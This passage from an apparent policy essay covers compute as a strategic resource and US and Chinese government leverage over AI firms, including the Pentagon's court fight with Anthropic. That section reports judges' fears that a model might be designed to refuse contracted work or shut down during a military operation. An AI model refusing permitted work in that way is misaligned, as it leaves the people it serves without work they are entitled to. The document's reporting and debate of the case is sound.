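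Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia. The court-appointed managers stayed in charge, while the Chinese subsidiary stopped taking orders from the Netherlands. By August 2026 the dispute had spread to Chinese courts. One froze assets worth 2.14 billion yuan and Nexperia's stakes in four of its Chinese subsidiaries, according to *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Nexperia said its daily operations would continue.

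In November Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and Nexperia's own Chinese subsidiary for an estimated $2 billion, as Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports. The Amsterdam court then ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling had no effect in China. The court-appointed managers are now looking for investors to take a stake in Nexperia, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says the managers have proposed separating the Chinese business, but they deny planning a split.

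By mid-November 2026, Wingtech's shares had lost more than 70 percent of their value that year. The Dutch authorities have kept control of the European business, but each side holds only part of what used to be a single production chain. For simple chips, each may be able to build or buy the missing part, but a government that seized an advanced AI chip factory would have far more to replace.

### Could a country become an "AI oil state"?

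IAPS argues that compute is a strategic resource, as oil was. It is scarce, since demand for the best chips far exceeds supply, and a leading Nvidia chip cost about three times as much in 2025 as five years earlier, after adjusting for inflation. It is concentrated, with Nvidia holding an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the AI chip market. Governments can also control it, as American limits on chip exports to China have shown.

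The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 matched an American model from the previous year at about a tenth of the training cost. This could be taken as evidence that efficient programming can replace chips, but IAPS argues that companies use such savings to train larger models and serve more customers, so they keep buying more chips. The record of the past decade supports IAPS's argument.

Leicht accepts that compute is important but doubts that most countries can gain power by hosting it. He compares a possible "AI oil state" to a major oil producer of the 2010s with around 5 percent of world output. The AI state could earn money by renting out chips, sell to countries that had fallen behind, and restrict supply using repairs or power shortages as a pretext. In a conflict between the United States and China, it could change sides and take its chips with it.

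In 2025 Leicht thought only the Emirates was on course for this. In the best case, he expected it to have computing power equal to about 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2026, and eventually 5 to 10 percent of the world's supply. The Abu Dhabi campus is far behind that pace. Its first two buildings are not yet in full operation, and even if each of their chips matched five H100s, the total would equal fewer than 800,000 H100s. Leicht expected the European Union's planned large data centers and France's own projects to provide perhaps 2 percent of world supply combined.

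The two arguments are compatible because they concern different countries. IAPS's evidence that governments can control compute mostly concerns the United States, which can restrict what chip companies sell. Leicht's doubts are about the countries where the chips end up. An oil state could keep pumping oil for decades without its former concessionaire, but an AI oil state would need new chips every few years from the country it was trying to influence.

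Leicht thinks a host's lasting advantage is the ability to provide power and buildings quickly when other countries cannot. This advantage is real because grid connections can take years. A host could charge for it, but would need customers without alternatives to gain political power from it.

American control may not last either. Woodward and Rogoyski point to satellite navigation. The United States could deny others its GPS signal in a crisis, so Europe built its own system despite their long alliance, and Russia and China also built theirs. A competing chip industry would be harder to build than a set of satellites, but every sudden cut-off gives other countries another reason to try to build one.

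### Could hosts bargain together?

Data-center hosts are in a much weaker position than the six Gulf governments at Tehran in 1971, which controlled most of the replacement oil. According to IAPS, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity in 2025 and China had 15 percent. An organization of all the other countries would have controlled about a tenth.

A developer that disliked the group's terms could build in the United States, or in any country outside the group with enough electricity. Hosts that wanted a common minimum tax would have to stop undercutting one another for new projects, which is hard while so many are trying to enter the business.

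Two conditions could strengthen them. Nobody can stockpile the output of an AI model, so customers would feel an interruption at once unless another data center had room for their work. Data centers are also becoming unpopular in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey in which opposition to local data centers rose by 12 percentage points in four months. If American companies could no longer build enough at home, foreign sites would become harder to replace.

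Even then, a joint refusal would put each member's chip supply at risk. The Commerce Department approves buyers one at a time, so it could reward the first host to abandon the refusal. The Gulf states have so far moved closer to the United States. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* notes that Qatar and the Emirates are among ten signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration, a State Department initiative on AI and supply chains.

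A buyers' group is more realistic. Yew and colleagues describe an AI guide that Singapore and Rwanda drew up for the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 countries, encouraging members to combine their demand and talent. Such a group might win lower prices or a promise of notice before a cut-off. American developers earn a growing part of their revenue abroad, so they would have some reason to negotiate. Nvidia would have less reason to while it has more orders than it can fill.

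## How home governments are gaining control over AI companies

Countries that host data centers depend mostly on American companies for chips and models. As the home state of those companies, the United States can give them orders, buy shares in them, charge them for permission to sell, or stop buying from them. Since August 2025 it has done or threatened all of these.

| Instrument | Power it affects | Legal basis | Position by December 2026 |
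|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in Intel | Income, and a little ownership | Terms of federal grants | In place since August 2025 |
| Shares in AI developers | Income, and ownership if the stake is large | No specific law | Remarks, a reported offer and a senator's proposal |
| Part of the revenue from chips sold to China | Income | Export licenses, then a tariff | In place, but dependent on Chinese buyers |
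| Exclusion from defense work | Choice of buyers and uses | Two supply-chain laws | Courts disagree |
| Defense Production Act | Choice of buyers, perhaps output | A 1950 law | A threat in February 2026 |
| Licenses for foreign users | Choice of buyers | Export control law | In use since June 2026 |

None of these instruments lets the government set what a developer charges for access.

### Shares in Intel and in AI developers

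In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10 percent of Intel, which makes advanced processors in its own American factories. The government paid $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share, using grants it had already promised the company, mostly under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. That law has no provision for taking shares in return for grants, so the deal depended on Intel agreeing to new terms.

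The US government received no seat on Intel's board and promised to vote with the board on most matters, whereas Britain obtained two directors and a veto when it bought into Anglo-Persian. But the US government can buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share if the company gives up majority ownership of its factory business. This discourages Intel from selling control of that business, because the cheap new shares would come at the other shareholders' expense.

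President Trump has since treated Intel as a model. On June 5, 2026, he told reporters that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Later that month he argued that such stakes would make the American people rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies.

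In early July, news outlets reported that OpenAI had offered to give the government 5 percent of the company (Deutscher, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, 2026). Anthropic and the administration denied having discussed a stake in Anthropic (PYMNTS, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026). Earlier reports had named both companies as taking part in preliminary talks (cited in R Street Institute, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

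By the fall, Trump had still not decided whether the government should take shares in the leading AI developers. In a September 28 interview with TIME, he ruled out nationalizing them, but when asked about taking shares he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) also reports Trump's estimate that the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion, nearly seven times what it paid.

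A 5 percent stake would add little to what the government can already collect. The federal tax on corporate profits is 21 percent. If a developer earned $100 in taxable profit and paid everything left after tax to its shareholders, the government would collect $21 in tax and $3.95 in dividends.

| Government's stake | Tax | Dividend | Government take |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $21.00 | $0.00 | $21.00 |
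| 5 percent | $21.00 | $3.95 | $24.95 |
| 50 percent | $21.00 | $39.50 | $60.50 |

With half the shares, the government would receive a larger part of the profit than Saudi Arabia did in 1950 and could probably choose the directors, but a 5 percent stake would allow neither. If a company has yet to make large profits, a stake has one advantage over a tax, because the government could sell its shares as soon as investors expected those profits.

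### A cut of chip sales to China

Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed in August 2025 to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China. In return, they received export licenses. That December, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, if the government received 25 percent.

The legal basis was weak because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law of 2018 forbids charging a fee for a license application. In January 2026 the administration instead put a 25 percent tariff on these chips as they entered the United States. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and new export rules required them to be tested in the United States before they went on to China, so the government could collect an import tax on goods meant for export.

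Like an oil royalty, the charge takes a fixed percentage before profit is calculated. The income also depends on the Chinese government, which discouraged purchases of Nvidia's weaker H20 chip in 2025 and held up the first H200s in early 2026.

The arrangement also gives Washington a reason to approve sales that its export controls were meant to prevent. A host state that wanted more oil revenue had a similar reason to let a company pump faster, but it did not usually see the buyer as a military rival.

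### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

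According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the department used the model. In the fall of 2025 the department nevertheless demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two, because it thought that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

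On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. He said the department had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare the company a risk to the department's supply chain, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

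Amodei refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. The ban on contractors threatened Anthropic far more than losing its own contract did. The company estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

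Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* explains that the department then sent Anthropic two letters, one under a law covering the department's own power to exclude risky suppliers and the other under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and won only one case.

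On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the first designation. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Under Secretary Emil Michael had weakened the department's case by writing to Anthropic, one day after the designation was completed, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin also blocked Trump's order to the agencies and the ban on contractors, but accepted that the department could choose its own AI supplier.

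The appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one on September 25. The majority was concerned that an overly constrained model could shut down during a military operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered part of the contract. The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

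Judge Lin stressed that Anthropic has no access to a model once the department is running it, while Judge Katsas was concerned with how the company designs the model beforehand. His concern is harder to dismiss for AI than for oil, because a customer that wants to keep up needs a new version every few months and has to trust the supplier each time. But the same concern applies to every AI developer, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models.

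Thayer (2026) supports the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential military technology keeping control over its lawful uses. Anthropic argues that the appeals court's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

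Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings favoring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon never obtained Claude on its own terms, but it did change the terms on which AI companies do business with it. In February, Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, noted that other leading developers had reportedly accepted its conditions for unclassified work, and that xAI had accepted them for classified work. By September, the department expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic within weeks (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It could replace Claude much as the majors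 had replaced Iranian oil. The replacement may not be complete, because in August the government was still discussing using Anthropic's newer Mythos model for sensitive work.

### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and contains several powers of very different strength. President Biden used the weakest in a 2023 order requiring AI developers to report on their training runs and safety tests. President Trump later revoked the order.

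A stronger power lets the government have its orders filled first. An AI developer would have to serve the military before other customers, but would sell it the same product it sells them. Government agencies routinely use this power when they buy equipment and software.

The strongest powers let the president decide how a company distributes its goods and services and make it accept a contract. The government used them during the Korean War to ration metals such as copper and aluminum. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that presidents had hardly used the power to allocate goods since then.

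Whether these powers cover Hegseth's demand depends on whether Claude without usage limits counts as a different product. The government could argue that it is the same model on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of what it sells and that it offers nobody an unrestricted version. Federal regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. Rozenshtein thinks that neither argument is certain to win but that the law's broad language about conditions slightly favors the government.

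An order to retrain Claude would be much harder to defend, because it would make the company build something new. In 2016 a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the government unlock an iPhone, though the government relied on a weaker law in that case. Retraining could also raise a free speech question if courts treat a developer's choices about how its model should behave as expression. Under such an order, officials would decide how the company makes its product as well as who can buy it.

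Even the strongest of these powers would leave the company in private hands. The original act also let the president requisition property and control prices, but Congress allowed those parts to lapse in 1953.

Baker has observed that such a law can get results merely by being available, but Anthropic refused despite the threat. Hegseth then chose the supply-chain designation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the military could not do without Claude.

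In September 2026 Trump said that the Defense Production Act and other national security laws already gave him the power to deal with threats from AI. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, adds that nobody has tested these laws against the most advanced models, and that the act will expire in December unless Congress renews it. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes renewing it unchanged, arguing that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defense to subsidize favored industries.

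### Who may use the most advanced models

The US government has gone furthest in deciding which foreigners can use American models. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 would have required a license to send the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply. Unlike that rule, the license requirement the Trump administration imposed on Anthropic in June 2026 covered people who used the models over the internet without having a copy of the weights.

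The Commerce Department could give Anthropic orders without owning shares in it, signing a contract with it or paying for the business the company lost when it switched off both models. Arab governments had similar power during the 1973 embargo, but only over oil from their own territory, while a home state can give orders about everything a developer based there sells.

Trump still opposes AI regulation in general and told TIME that it could put companies out of business, but in the same interview he threatened developers with penalties if their AI agents broke into government systems. His administration has therefore avoided general rules while giving orders to individual companies, which makes it hard for other companies to know what it will demand of them.

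### China's hold over its developers

The Chinese government can put more pressure on companies and their founders. Developers must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer a chatbot to the public. State funds hold "golden shares" of about 1 percent in units of ByteDance and Alibaba, which both build leading models. The ByteDance stake came with a board seat. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock listing of Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant Group, less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized them in a speech. The developer DeepSeek restricted foreign travel by some of its staff in 2025, according to press reports. In January 2026 the commerce ministry announced a review of Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, although Manus had already moved to Singapore. Because the Chinese state has such powers over people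 and business deals, it has little need to own a large share of the companies.

### The arguments about public ownership

The British government in 1914 and the American government in 1943 wanted a secure supply of fuel for their armed forces. Trump argues for government ownership of shares in AI companies mostly as a way to give the public part of the profits. The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of AI is closer to the earlier military motive.

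In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, an August 2026 essay, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the two companies may never be profitable. A model is expensive to train and goes out of date within months, while rivals give away models that are only slightly worse. If investors give up on the companies, Schneier and Sanders want the government to turn their research into national laboratories and run their computing like a public utility. The public could then insist on open models, properly licensed training data and no advertising.

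Their proposal would let the government buy at a low price, after a collapse. But neither company has collapsed, and if one did, its most valuable asset would be its staff. Schneier and Sanders would cut the highest salaries to civil service levels and let dissatisfied employees leave. They assume that enough talented people would stay because they believed in a public laboratory's mission. Some researchers might, especially if private companies had stopped hiring, but this assumption is the least certain part of the plan.

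Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, rejects public ownership in every form. He calls full ownership "hard" nationalization, and government stakes and profit sharing "soft" nationalization. In his view, both replace competition with political decisions about which companies to support and which technical methods to develop. He would address AI's risks with broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

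The mixed record of state oil companies does not settle this dispute. AI methods change much faster than oil production methods, so an official who backed the wrong method could do more damage. Thierer's objection is much stronger against a government that runs a laboratory than against one that passively owns 5 percent of it. Intel's management, for example, still chooses the company's technology.

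Other writers expected governments to gain control without owning the companies. In their 2024 essay *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke predicted that the US government would combine many smaller powers over AI developers, because this would meet its security goals at much lower cost than taking them over. Events since then fit this prediction better than one of sudden nationalization. By late 2026 the government had influenced who could use the models and for what purpose, but the companies still collected nearly all the income and decided what to build.

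### What stands in the way of a takeover

Cost is an obvious obstacle to nationalization. Schneier and Sanders recall talk of trillion-dollar valuations when OpenAI and Anthropic filed for stock market listings in June. At that price, buying both would cost $2 trillion, ten times the roughly $200 billion that Congress spends on research and development. Venezuela could pay about book value for its oil industry in 1976, but the US Constitution requires just compensation for property the government takes, and American courts normally measure that by market value. An AI developer's market value consists mostly of expected profits.

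The government can avoid this cost by exchanging something else for shares, as it did with Intel's grants. It could offer developers contracts, electricity or permission to sell abroad. OpenAI's reported offer suggests that a company may volunteer shares, presumably because it expects to benefit from having the government as a shareholder.

A president would also need a law authorizing a seizure. In 1952 Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. The Anthropic case suggests that courts would be slower to stop lesser measures. Lin relied mainly on evidence that officials wanted to punish a critic, and she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. If officials had said less about their motives, she might have had weaker grounds for ruling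 against the government.

Even a lawful takeover of an AI developer could not make the staff stay. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI and built one of its main rivals. The government would keep the model weights, but they would soon be out of date. It would have to pay the researchers enough to keep them, much as Saudi Arabia rewarded Aramco's former owners for staying involved.

The company's foreign business would be at risk too. Developers rent computing power and sell services in many countries, and those countries might treat a state-owned developer as an arm of the US government. An American developer's foreign offices would find it harder to break away than Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary did, because they depend on models that the company controls. But foreign customers could switch to another supplier.

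Finally, a government that owns shares in a company has a financial interest in how it regulates that company. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises this problem. If a safety rule reduced the value of a $1 trillion developer by a tenth, a government with 5 percent would lose $5 billion on its shares, and one with half would lose $50 billion. A government without shares would still lose some tax revenue, but the loss on shares would appear at once and come from a single company.

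Ownership would also give the government a reason to favor one developer over another. When OpenAI reportedly offered its shares in July, the Pentagon was in court trying to exclude Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. If the government had owned part of OpenAI, it would have profited from any business Anthropic lost to OpenAI. Equal stakes in every large developer would remove that incentive, but the government would still have a reason to protect them all from newcomers.
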